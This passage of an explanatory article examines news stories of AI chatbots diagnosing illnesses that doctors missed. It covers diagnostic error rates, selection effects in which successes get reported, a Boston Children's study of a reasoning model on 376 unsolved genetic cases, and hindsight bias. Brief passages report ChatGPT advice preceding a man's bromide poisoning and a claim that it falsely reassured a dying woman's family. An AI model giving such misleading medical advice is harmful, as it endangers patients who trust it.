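Newman-Toker and colleagues started from patients who have a disease, rather than from all adults. For 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of new US cases a year by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. They then scaled up to all diseases and estimated that 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled after a missed or late diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Using a more cautious count of cases, they estimated 549,000.

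Their miss rates for individual diseases are more useful for judging a claim that doctors missed something. Doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, 17.5% of strokes and 62% of spinal abscesses, which are pockets of infection around the spinal cord. The US has about 1.2 million heart attacks a year and only 14,000 spinal abscesses. The rarer of the 15 diseases tend to have higher miss rates. Neither tethered cord syndrome nor HSP is on the list, but it is probably not unusual for a doctor to miss a condition that rare.

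*How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), an editorial in the same journal, criticizes the harm estimate. The estimate assumes that about 31% of errors lead to serious harm, a figure that Newman-Toker and colleagues then adjusted for each disease. It comes from 374 deaths and disabilities among 1,216 errors in five studies. In two of those studies, researchers asked doctors to recall an error, and the doctors probably remembered the ones that ended badly. The same selection effect makes chatbot stories an unreliable guide to hit rates. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues consider half a million a better estimate. They would also say that errors contributed to these outcomes rather than caused them, because without a control group it is hard to know how the patients would have fared with the right diagnosis. They still regard the problem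 as real and large.

In December 2022, a report on emergency departments by a Johns Hopkins team, also led by Newman-Toker, had caused a louder argument. Headlines announced more than seven million wrong diagnoses a year. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the national totals were extrapolated from four small studies outside the US. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the report's death rate of 0.2% came from a single death in one small study. That death was statistically compatible with anything from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The team called this range implausibly wide and substituted a narrower one. Hardeep Singh, who led the outpatient estimate, had complained about "cherry picking" in a draft. Mark Graber, who reviewed the report and later co-wrote the editorial,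 thought the team had been honest about the few studies it had. The later estimate of 795,000 takes its miss rates for five diseases from this report, but its main calculation doesn't use the disputed death rate.

Estimates from other countries are much lower. Dahm and Morris (2025) give figures of 140,000 diagnostic errors a year in Australia, 21,000 of them causing serious harm. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of 21 English general practices, cites 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them due to diagnostic error. The table converts the estimates to a common scale.

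| Estimate | What it counts | Per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, US | Outpatient errors that could lead to severe harm (adults) | about 2,500 |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, US | Deaths and permanent disabilities, all settings | about 250 |
| Dahm and Morris, Australia | Errors causing serious harm | about 75 |
| Rate cited for England | Avoidable significant harm from diagnosis in general practice | about 21 |

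The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Most of the gap must come from what researchers count, since doctors in the US are surely not 100 times worse than doctors in England. Errors that could have caused harm are much more common than errors that did, and a count limited to general practice leaves out the rest of medicine. Some researchers avoid the word "error". *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a Swiss study, counts discrepancies between two diagnoses because the term "diagnostic error" is so hard to apply.

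The exact figure matters little for judging a chatbot story, because even the low estimates imply thousands of seriously harmful errors a year in a large country. That leaves many missed diagnoses for a chatbot to find.

### The wait for a rare diagnosis

Long searches and wrong explanations are common for people with rare diseases. Faye and colleagues surveyed 6,507 patients with a confirmed rare disease, or their relatives, in 41 European countries. Diagnosis came an average of 4.7 years after the first symptoms. The median was about nine months, but a quarter waited five years or more, which raised the average. Some 22% had consulted at least eight health professionals, and 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis. The survey counted cases where doctors neglected the symptoms or attributed them to psychological causes as misdiagnoses, so Phoebe Tesoriere's "anxiety" would have been included.

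The survey could be biased in either direction. It recruited people through patient organisations, social media and an existing panel, and those who had waited a long time for a diagnosis may have been more likely to respond. But the analysis leaves out everyone who is still waiting, and some of them will wait the longest. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* covers 7,909 patients in southern Italy and gives a shorter average delay of 3.4 years, but the share who waited more than a year was nearly the same, at 46% compared with 48% in the European survey.

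Patients who see many doctors also tend to wait longer for a diagnosis. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases* analysed 1,216 Spanish patients and found that those who had visited more than ten specialists had 2.6 times the odds of waiting over a year. People whose disease is hard to diagnose keep seeing more doctors, so this doesn't mean that seeing specialists delays the diagnosis.

Alex's three-year search was thus shorter than the European average, though his 17 doctors put him among the 22% who saw eight or more. Rare diseases together affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the population, or about 30 million people in Europe. Even if the true share with eight or more consultations were a tenth of what the survey found, more than half a million Europeans could say that a long series of doctors had missed their disease.

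### What 17 misses mean

When 17 doctors miss a disease, the reason may be that the case was very hard rather than that the doctors were incompetent. Suppose the case is moderately hard, and each doctor independently has a 20% chance of finding the disease. The probability that all 17 miss it is 0.8 to the 17th power, or about 2%. If the case is very hard and each doctor has only a 2% chance, the probability is 0.98 to the 17th power, or about 71%. Seventeen misses are therefore more than 30 times as likely in the very hard case as in the moderately hard one.

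As patients see more doctors, the easier cases get diagnosed and hard cases make up more of those left. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with undiagnosed diseases, 900 have a 20% chance of being diagnosed by each doctor they see, and the other 100 have a 2% chance. The first doctor diagnoses about 18% of the whole group. After 17 doctors, about 20 of the 900 and 71 of the 100 are still undiagnosed, so the share of hard cases has risen from 10% to 78%. An eighteenth doctor as good as the first would diagnose only 6% of the remaining patients.

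If a model diagnosed 10% of these 91 patients, it would be doing better than the eighteenth doctor. But comparing it with the first 17 would be a mistake. They diagnosed 909 of the original 1,000 patients, and they score zero among the 91 only because that group is made up of patients they all missed. A newspaper reader who hears only about the 91 would see none of the doctors' correct diagnoses.

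The calculation also assumes that every doctor had a realistic chance of making the diagnosis. Alex's dentist had almost no chance of finding a tethered spinal cord. If only five of the 17 doctors had a realistic chance, at 20% each, the probability that all 17 miss the diagnosis rises from 2% to 33%. Each referral comes with a question, such as whether a headache is a migraine, and a specialist can answer it competently without considering the disease that explains the patient's other symptoms.

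The doctors are also not independent of one another. Once one of them has written "anxiety" or "migraine" in the notes, the next has a reason to stop looking. Suppose that in half of all patients, an early mistake in the record cuts every later doctor's chance of finding the disease from 20% to 2%. The average chance is then 11%. Seventeen doctors would all miss the disease in 37% of cases, compared with 14% if each had an independent 11% chance of finding it. *Framing diagnostic error* notes that when several clinicians agree on a diagnosis, an error may come to light only in retrospect or after a complaint.

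The same record can also mislead a chatbot. Courtney added a clue of her own, so we can't tell from her account how much the chatbot helped and how much the new information did.

### Whether another doctor would have found it

A chatbot often reviews a case after several doctors have, so a fair comparison is how often one more doctor would have made the diagnosis. Research on second opinions gives a rough idea.

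The best-known study comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large US medical centre. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices sent there in 2009 and 2010. According to Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients*, the final diagnosis was completely different in 21% of cases, a better-defined version of the original in 66%, and the same in 12%. In its press release, Mayo Clinic combined the first two groups and reported that "as many as 88 percent" of patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis.

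Most of the cases in the 88% were not mistakes, because a primary care doctor who refers a patient with a provisional diagnosis expects the specialists to refine it. The 21% applies only to patients whose doctors thought they needed a referral, and calling it an error rate assumes that the Mayo Clinic's diagnosis was right. When patients themselves ask for another opinion, doctors change the diagnosis less often, in 13% to 15% of cases according to the studies in the systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, 13 of 120 cancer patients (11%) received a change of diagnosis that mattered for their treatment.

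A disagreement between two doctors does not show which one is right, and how often doctors disagree varies a great deal. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* found two studies that compared diagnoses. The first and second opinions agreed for 53% of patients in one study and 96% in the other.

Most of these patients already had a diagnosis, unlike the people in chatbot stories. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) covers a closer match, 173 patients who came to a university hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, for a second opinion. Of the 147 who arrived without a diagnosis, 21 (14%) received one, with an exact 95% interval of about 9% to 21%. Dutch second opinions take place at the same level of care, so the new doctors were not better qualified than the earlier ones. The most common new diagnoses were a trapped nerve in the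 abdominal wall and irritable bowel syndrome, rather than exotic diseases.

This 14% is a useful yardstick, with some allowances. A third of the patients came because of fatigue, and some of them may have had no identifiable disease, so the success rate among those who did was probably higher. The Utrecht doctors could also examine their patients and order tests, and half of their diagnoses took more than 64 days. Of the standard blood tests, 89% were repeats, as were between 23% and 33% of the scans, endoscopies and tissue tests. If a model named the right disease for 14% of such patients from the notes alone, it would match a second human opinion at far lower cost. Laboratories can also find missed diagnoses by re-examining the genetic data of unsolved cases.

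Another doctor, Holly Gilmer, did look at Alex's case, but she already knew that his mother suspected a tethered cord, so it is unclear whether she would have found it unprompted. If most neurosurgeons would have seen it in the MRI images, ChatGPT helped mainly by getting Alex to the right kind of doctor.

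## Which cases become stories

Readers know about Alex because ChatGPT's suggestion turned out to be right. If the neurosurgeon had found nothing wrong with his spinal cord, Courtney would have had no story for TODAY. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by people reporting some outcomes more often than others. It makes success stories a very poor guide to how often a model is right, even when every one of them is true.

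### What the number of stories depends on

The number of success stories is roughly the product of three quantities:

stories = people who ask × hit rate × chance that a success becomes public

Suppose a million people with an unexplained illness describe it to a chatbot, and it names the right disease for 1% of them. If one success in 100 becomes public, readers will see 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 stories. The chatbot will also have failed 990,000 people. Very different combinations give the same 100 stories:

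| People who ask | Hit rate | Successes that become public | Stories | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 9,990,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 990,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 90,000 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 |

The hit rates in the table differ by a factor of 500. To estimate the hit rate from the number of stories, a reader would need to know how many people asked a model and what share of successes become public. Nobody has measured either for unexplained illnesses. The formula is approximate because some stories concern doubtful diagnoses, like the one about the MTHFR gene, and many outlets can cover the same case.

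Selection also reduces how much one success counts as evidence. If a case was not selected because the model solved it, a success is 10 times as likely from a model that solves 50% of such cases as from one that solves 5%. If only successes are reported, the relevant probability is that the reader would hear of any success at all. Suppose a hospital tries a model on ten patients and announces only that it solved "a case". The weaker model would produce at least one success 40% of the time and the stronger one 99.9% of the time, so the announcement favours the stronger model by only about 2.5 to 1. With 100 patients, the ratio drops to 1.006 to 1.

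If a million people ask and one success in 100 becomes public, the weaker model would produce about 500 stories and the stronger one about 5,000. A reader is practically certain to come across a success either way, so reading one doesn't change the odds of which model it is. Someone who thought it was nine times as likely to be the weaker model should still think so afterwards.

Readers can't judge a model by the total number of stories unless they know what share of its successes become public. A total of 500 stories could come from the weaker model if one success in 100 becomes public, or from the stronger model if one in 1,000 does.

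Stories do rule out hit rates very close to zero. If a million people had asked an AI model for a diagnosis and one in 100 successes became public, a hit rate of 0.03% would produce three stories on average. If no story had ever appeared, the hit rate would therefore probably be lower than that.

### How many people ask

The largest figures come from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. That figure was based on the company's analysis of conversations with users' identities removed. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million.

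Surveys in the US also show heavy use. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the company's own survey, in which three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare within three months. The two organisations may have asked about different things or reached different people, but an estimate of how many people ask could be wrong by a factor of two, depending on which survey it uses.

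None of these figures is a count of people with an unexplained illness. Many health questions have nothing to do with diagnosis. ChatGPT users send between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance alone, according to the same OpenAI report. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey report, lists making one's own diagnosis as one of several reasons, along with learning more about laboratory results.

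A model that usually fails to diagnose illnesses doctors could not explain could still produce many news stories, because so many people use it. If one in 1,000 of the 300 million weekly users asked about such an illness, that would be 300,000 people. If the model diagnosed 1% of them correctly and one in 100 of those successes became public, there would be 30 stories. If different people asked every week, there would be more than 1,500 stories a year.

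Stories also become more frequent as more people use AI. The rise from 17% to 29% in KFF's polls would produce about 70% more stories in the US even if the hit rate stayed the same. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, a survey report from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. Older people are ill more often, so the number of puzzling cases brought to AI may have grown faster than overall use. The models have improved a great deal over the same period, but the growing frequency of stories is poor evidence of that.

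### Patients, editors and companies

Patients are the first to decide whether a case becomes public. Someone whose chatbot named the right disease has a confirmed diagnosis, a grievance against earlier doctors and a story with a surprising ending. If the chatbot was wrong, the patient usually still has an unexplained illness, and may not learn of the mistake unless somebody finds the disease.

Yam reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health information find it helpful, but that doesn't fill this gap. An answer can be helpful without containing a diagnosis, and a wrong answer can feel helpful until a test contradicts it.

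News agencies and editors then choose among the patients who come forward. Doctors found Lauren Bannon's thyroid cancer after ChatGPT had suggested Hashimoto's disease, and the press covered her story before OpenAI wrote about her. Fox News' *AI has put medicine in 'hyper speed,' Dr. Marc Siegel says* credits the story to Kennedy News and Media, an agency that supplies stories to other outlets. Many outlets can run the same patient's story, so a reader who counts articles will overestimate the number of cases.

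News stories can also leave out details that favour the doctors. According to Fox News, Bannon's doctors said she had rheumatoid arthritis "despite testing negative for the condition", which makes them look careless. OpenAI says a specialist diagnosed *seronegative* rheumatoid arthritis, a recognised form of the disease in which the usual antibody tests are negative. The negative result therefore did not contradict the diagnosis.

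In its account of Bannon's case, published in February 2026, OpenAI adds that she asked ChatGPT "what mimics rheumatoid arthritis?", so she had already given it the doctors' diagnosis and her doubts about it. Her clinician at first resisted the antibody test because her other thyroid results were normal. Her antibody level was about six times normal. Bannon believes ChatGPT kept the cancer from spreading, but OpenAI quotes no doctor on whether it did.

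The article is one of twenty pieces in OpenAI's collection *Healthcare*, all favourable to the technology. Only a few concern a disease that doctors had missed. Others describe ChatGPT helping with an insurance appeal, a laboratory's software, and a husky puppy that had stopped playing. ChatGPT told the puppy's owner to see a vet, who diagnosed parvovirus.

OpenAI uses some of the same people in its policy report *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, where it also asks US regulators for a clearer route to market for consumer AI medical devices. One of them is Ayrin Santoso, who used ChatGPT when her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and her mother went to hospital. The policy report describes Santoso as a tax professional from San Francisco, and the *Healthcare* collection adds that she works for OpenAI. Her mother may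 have recovered exactly as described, but OpenAI can hear from its own employees more easily than from most other users.

A company can honestly publish its successes, and readers expect it to, but they can't treat those cases as a representative sample. OpenAI can count health conversations, but it can't tell from them alone how often ChatGPT gets the diagnosis right, because most never record what the patient turned out to have. It would have to follow a sample of users, including those who stopped using ChatGPT because it didn't help, until a laboratory or specialist had settled their diagnoses.

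### Stories of harm

Selection also affects stories in which a chatbot hurt someone. In 2025, doctors in Seattle published a case report about a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they did not know exactly what ChatGPT had told him. The stories about Alex and Phoebe Tesoriere also lack the conversations.

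Bromide poisoning is rare enough today that doctors have a reason to write up a case, regardless of its cause. They wouldn't write up a patient who got slightly bad advice about salt and ignored it.

IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (2026) reports a woman's claim that ChatGPT misread her mother's cancer records, gave false reassurance about how long her mother had to live and discouraged urgent family conversations before her death. Like the success stories, this account comes from one person and was newsworthy because of its outcome.

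Comparing the number of success stories with the number of harm stories doesn't show which outcome is more common, because the share of each that becomes public is unknown. Suppose a reader finds 100 stories of success and 10 of harm, and one success in 100 becomes public. There were then 10,000 successes. If one harm in 1,000 becomes public, there were also 10,000 harms, but if one in ten does, there were only 100. Either could be true, because serious harm attracts reporters and lawyers, but a patient who was wrongly reassured may die without anyone learning that a chatbot was involved. The most common failure is probably a list of diseases that neither helped nor harmed anyone, and such cases appear in neither group of stories.

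### A study that counted the failures

On June 18, 2026, Aaron Jaech and colleagues from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published a study in *NEJM AI*, a journal from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave a reasoning model, o3 Deep Research, the records of 376 patients with a suspected genetic disease that earlier analysis had not explained. Doctors then established 18 diagnoses, or 4.8%, from its suggestions. OpenAI helped to support the study and employs some of the co-authors, so it had an interest in the result, but the study reports the unsolved cases too, which lets readers see how often the method did not lead to a diagnosis.

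The patients' DNA had already been sequenced. The difficulty was deciding which of the many differences from typical DNA, called variants, caused the illness. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a recorded discussion with three of the researchers, Alan Beggs of the hospital says that a genome yields perhaps 500,000 variants. An analyst first removes those that are common in the population, leaving several thousand in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. Between 8,000 and 9,000 genes have a known link to disease, and no geneticist remembers them all.

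OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the rest of the procedure:

1. The team prepared a file for each patient. It contained the symptoms in a standard medical vocabulary, the patient's age and sex, sometimes a doctor's notes, and the filtered table of variants. The table showed how rare each variant was, its likely effect on a protein, and whether a public database called ClinVar already listed it as harmful. Most files included data from both parents.
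2. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and set out its evidence, including published research.
3. At least two team members reviewed each candidate, using the criteria that clinical laboratories apply to variants, and settled disagreements by consensus.
4. A certified laboratory tested the promising candidates. The team counted a diagnosis only if experts had classified the variant as disease-causing or probably so, the laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family.

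The researchers fixed this definition of a diagnosis in advance. It is a much stricter reference standard than most stories offer, but it still depends partly on the experts' judgement. The reviewers could also see how confident the model was, which may have influenced them. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, who warns that AI errors may be harder to spot in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer.

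### Tests on solved cases

Before trying the unsolved cases, the team tested the workflow on patients whose diagnosis was known. It found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions (94%). In a set of 57 neuromuscular cases, it gave the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 (79%). Requiring two correct runs guards against a single lucky one. In 15 further cases, sequenced with a technique that reads longer stretches of DNA, it named the right gene every time and both harmful copies in 12.

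These figures probably overstate how well the workflow would do on new cases, because the team used the solved cases to improve its instructions to the model. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI says in the recorded discussion that the team looked for the model's common mistakes, added warnings about them to the instructions, and saw the share of correct answers rise to 80–90%.

Catherine Brownstein of Boston Children's describes an early test in which the model solved 19 of 20 known cases. When the researchers re-examined the one it had apparently got wrong, they found that the patient had a second genetic problem they had missed. Spichak reports that the model solved all 20. The correction may well be right, but re-examining only the apparent errors can raise the model's score and never lower it. A fair check would also have re-examined some of the 19 agreements, in case the model and the doctors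 had both missed something.

Solved cases are also easier on average than unsolved ones, since somebody has already found the answer. The model gave the right answer for 93 of the 108 patients (86%) in the two larger sets, while only 4.8% of the unsolved cases led to a diagnosis. Some of the unsolved patients may have no single-gene disease at all. Others may have one that nobody has discovered yet, or that doesn't show up in the kind of data the model received.

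The 4.8% is therefore a *diagnostic yield*, the share of cases that ended in a confirmed diagnosis. The model's hit rate could be higher, because the right answer for the other 358 patients is unknown, and the model may have named the correct gene for some of them without anyone being able to confirm it.

Diagnostic yields depend heavily on which patients are counted. Spichak also reports on ThinkRare, an algorithm at a children's hospital in Ontario that searches health records for children who might have a rare disease. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a "70% success rate". If that means diagnoses per child tested, about 30 children were tested, out of several hundred thousand whose records the algorithm could search. The Boston team counted every patient whose file it gave to the model, all of whom specialists had already failed to diagnose, so the two percentages can't be used to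 rank the systems.

### Eighteen diagnoses and 358 cases without one

The paper's abstract, reproduced in *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped* (Najeeb, 2026), gives exact 95% intervals for each of the four patient groups.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8% to 16.0% |
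| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7% to 40.5% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9% to 7.5% |

Early psychosis had the highest yield, but the group had only 15 patients, so its interval includes every other group's yield except the 1% for sudden death. More than half of the cases were sudden deaths, many of which may have had no single-gene cause. Without that group, the yield would have been 16 out of 176, or 9%. The overall 4.8% therefore depends on the mix of patients as well as the model.

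Kyra Benton is one of the four neuromuscular successes. When she was nine, her mother noticed in karate class that she was no longer getting as low in her stances. She was also slowing down at soccer and walking on her toes. By 13 she used a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. Nearly 20 years of tests and consultations brought no diagnosis. Then the model's analysis led the team to a variant in a gene called HSPB8, and they diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal protein builds up in the muscle fibres. A genetic counsellor phoned her about a week before her 28th birthday. She told ABC News that she hadn't expected to get an answer in her lifetime.

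Told on its own, Kyra's case would be another story in which AI found what doctors had missed for two decades. It is better documented than Alex's, and a laboratory confirmed the result. But the table also shows that 57 other people with neuromuscular disease went through the same process and got no answer. A patient like Kyra considering the method could have expected roughly a 7% chance of a diagnosis, with an interval from 2% to 16%.

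Some news reports again left out the total number of cases, 376. ABC News wrote that the researchers had reviewed the genetic data "of 18 pediatric patients", as if the model had solved every case it received. After the *Independent* ran a version of the story, the moderator of HIFA, an online forum about health information, found the paper and objected that readers had not been told about the 376 cases. The moderator added that "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18".

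OpenAI has done something similar in its marketing. Its customer story *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, published three weeks before the paper, advertises "40+" diagnoses of previously unresolved rare conditions but doesn't give the number of cases attempted. The figure could be correct if the hospital had analysed more patients than the study covers. At the study's diagnosis rate, 40 diagnoses would take about 835 cases.

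OpenAI's recorded discussion opens with Stav Rones, who spent years looking for the cause of his rare condition. His search ended with genome sequencing, and he does not mention AI. A listener could easily count his case among the model's successes because he appears at an event about the model.

### What the model contributed

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were "rediscoveries", meaning that someone elsewhere had already diagnosed the patient but the research team's records did not include the diagnosis. They are a useful blind test because the model's suggestions matched answers reached independently, but they weren't diagnoses that all doctors had missed. Leaving them out gives 11 new diagnoses in 376 cases, or 2.9%.

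In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful or probably harmful. The model received a table of variants with a column for this information, so a much simpler program might have found some of the same answers. Brownstein calls some of the results "a no-brainer," since scientists had linked the gene to the disease only after the patient's original analysis.

A more impressive result involved a child with early psychosis. The model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. It suggested a 22q11.2 deletion, a missing piece of the chromosome that causes DiGeorge syndrome. The input data did not list the deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it. A program that only searched the table for variants already marked as harmful would have missed it.

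The model also proposed that a change in a gene called S1PR1 might cause vitiligo, a condition in which the skin loses pigment. Brownstein did not believe it at first, but the model had found a paper from about 2000 that supported the idea. The proposal is not among the 18 diagnoses. The team is now investigating it, but researchers have not yet confirmed it in the laboratory.

The main figure missing is the number of false leads. Beggs says that the model usually lists two to six possible variants per patient, and "maybe none is the right answer". Across 376 patients, that would be about 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 42 to 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every candidate, they would spend a combined 21 to 63 hours per diagnosis. The real figure could be much lower if reviewers started with the candidates to which the model gave the highest confidence.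 It could also be much higher, since Brownstein says that ruling out a single variant by hand can take several hours.

The team did not measure the time spent on false leads, the cost, or whether the diagnoses changed anyone's care. ABC News reports that the model took about six to ten minutes per case, but the reviewers' time is the scarce resource. Spichak writes that the hospital plans to measure false positives, time and cost in further work. Even 63 hours might be worth spending for a family that has waited 20 years.

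### What reanalysis finds without a language model

Some old cases become solvable simply because time has passed. OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, gains about 200 entries a year, according to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a study of Australian genetics services. The study also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies of reanalysis in patients whose first analysis had found nothing. After a median of about two years, 10% received a diagnosis (95% interval 6% to 13%), about twice the yield of the Boston study.

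The language model did not necessarily make things worse, because the Boston patients may have been harder to diagnose. Many had already been through several rounds of analysis. NBC News' *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors* reports Brownstein as saying that the hospital routinely checks its patients' genomes against newly identified genes. If so, the hospital had already made most of the diagnoses that new knowledge made easy. But Beggs says in the recorded discussion that the team had looked at many of the cases years ago and had never had a chance to go back to them. The model deserves much more credit if most of the 376 patients' genomes had been routinely rechecked than if most had gone years without review.

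Other reanalyses show how much the yield varies with the patients and the method. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes a European project, Solve-RD, in which an ordinary program searched 4,411 unsolved cases for rare variants already known to cause disease, and experts reviewed the results. Together they solved 120 cases, or 2.7%, close to the 2.9% in Boston after excluding the rediscoveries.

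Solve-RD did count its leads. The program returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, or about 6,400 in total and 53 for each solved case. That is within the rough range of 42 to 125 estimated above for the language model, so there is no clear sign that the model produced fewer false leads per diagnosis than a simple search. However, the patients were different, and the model's range is only a guess based on Beggs's description.

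In *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes*, researchers re-examined 553 patients with neurodevelopmental diseases whom they had first analysed in 2020. They diagnosed 33, about 6%. Only eight of these diagnoses depended on new entries in OMIM. In the other 25, the earlier computer analysis had missed the variant. A second look can therefore succeed because the first was incomplete, even when medical knowledge has hardly changed. The Boston yield in the same broad type of disease was higher, at 10%, but its interval, from 4.9% to 17.6%, includes 6%.

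*Lessons learned from additional research analyses of unsolved clinical exome cases* reports the highest yield, with a likely cause found in 27 of 74 families (36%). The researchers also sequenced more relatives and looked for larger missing or duplicated pieces of DNA, so they had information that the first laboratory lacked. Their total includes likely causes, while the Boston team counted only diagnoses that a certified laboratory had confirmed and families had received.

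Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who was not involved in the Boston study, told NBC News that a 5% yield was "truly meaningful" and could help hospitals work through large backlogs. That seems right even if an ordinary program could have found many of the same diagnoses, as long as nobody was going to run one. A hospital that already reanalyses cases regularly needs to know how many diagnoses the model would add.

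To find out, researchers could run the model and an up-to-date conventional program on the same unsolved cases, then have experts review both sets of candidates without knowing which system produced them. The researchers would count the diagnoses that only the model found, those that only the program found, and the false leads from each. Jaech and colleagues call for such comparisons in their conclusions. The comparisons would need to use newer models, because o3 Deep Research was already outdated when the paper appeared.

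At OpenAI's event, an audience member asked how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from giving it the right data. Shringarpure replied that bringing the data together was "definitely important" and could not recall whether the team had tested other models. The answer is unclear in Kyra's case. OpenAI notes that damaging variants in HSPB8 did not perfectly match the gene's best-known disorders, so a program that relied on a close match might have ranked hers too low for anyone to review.

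## Judging a case once the answer is known

Anyone who reads about Alex's case already knows that he had a tethered spinal cord, which the 17 doctors didn't know when they saw him. Knowing the diagnosis makes his uneven walk and his refusal to sit cross-legged look like plain signs of a spinal problem. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it.

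Outcome bias is the related mistake of judging a decision by its result rather than by what the person making it could have known. A doctor who sends a patient home after a careful examination has made the same decision whether the patient recovers or dies the next day. Unlike hindsight bias, which makes the result seem more likely than it was, outcome bias can change the verdict on the decision even when everyone agrees how likely the result was.

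Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told 20 undergraduates the odds and the outcome of medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

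Baron and Hershey also explain that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If the decision maker knew more than the judge does, a bad result is some evidence that the decision maker overlooked something. Nobody has published the notes of Alex's doctors, so three years without a diagnosis are some reason to suspect a mistake. Anyone who had the notes should judge the doctors by them rather than by the outcome.

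### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started this research. Students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a colonial war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Fischhoff told the other groups that a particular outcome had happened, which was usually false. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who were told nothing. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

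Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome did little to help. When Fischhoff tried this with a new group, the difference was still 9.2 points. Another group had to guess how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. Readers do something similar when they imagine what Alex's neurologist should have thought.

The answer also changed which details seemed relevant to the students, who rated each one on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

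Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The effect is probably real, since experiments on doctors have found it too, but its size is less certain than Fischhoff's consistent results suggest.

In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians the history of a 37-year-old bartender with painful, swollen joints. One group estimated the probability of four diagnoses without being told the answer. They gave 44% to Reiter's syndrome, a joint inflammation that follows an infection, and 29% to gout. The other four groups each read an opening sentence that named one of the four as the diagnosis before giving their estimates. The sentence made no clear difference for the two likely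 diagnoses, but it raised estimates two- to threefold for the two unlikely ones, and the diseases in AI stories are nearly always unlikely.

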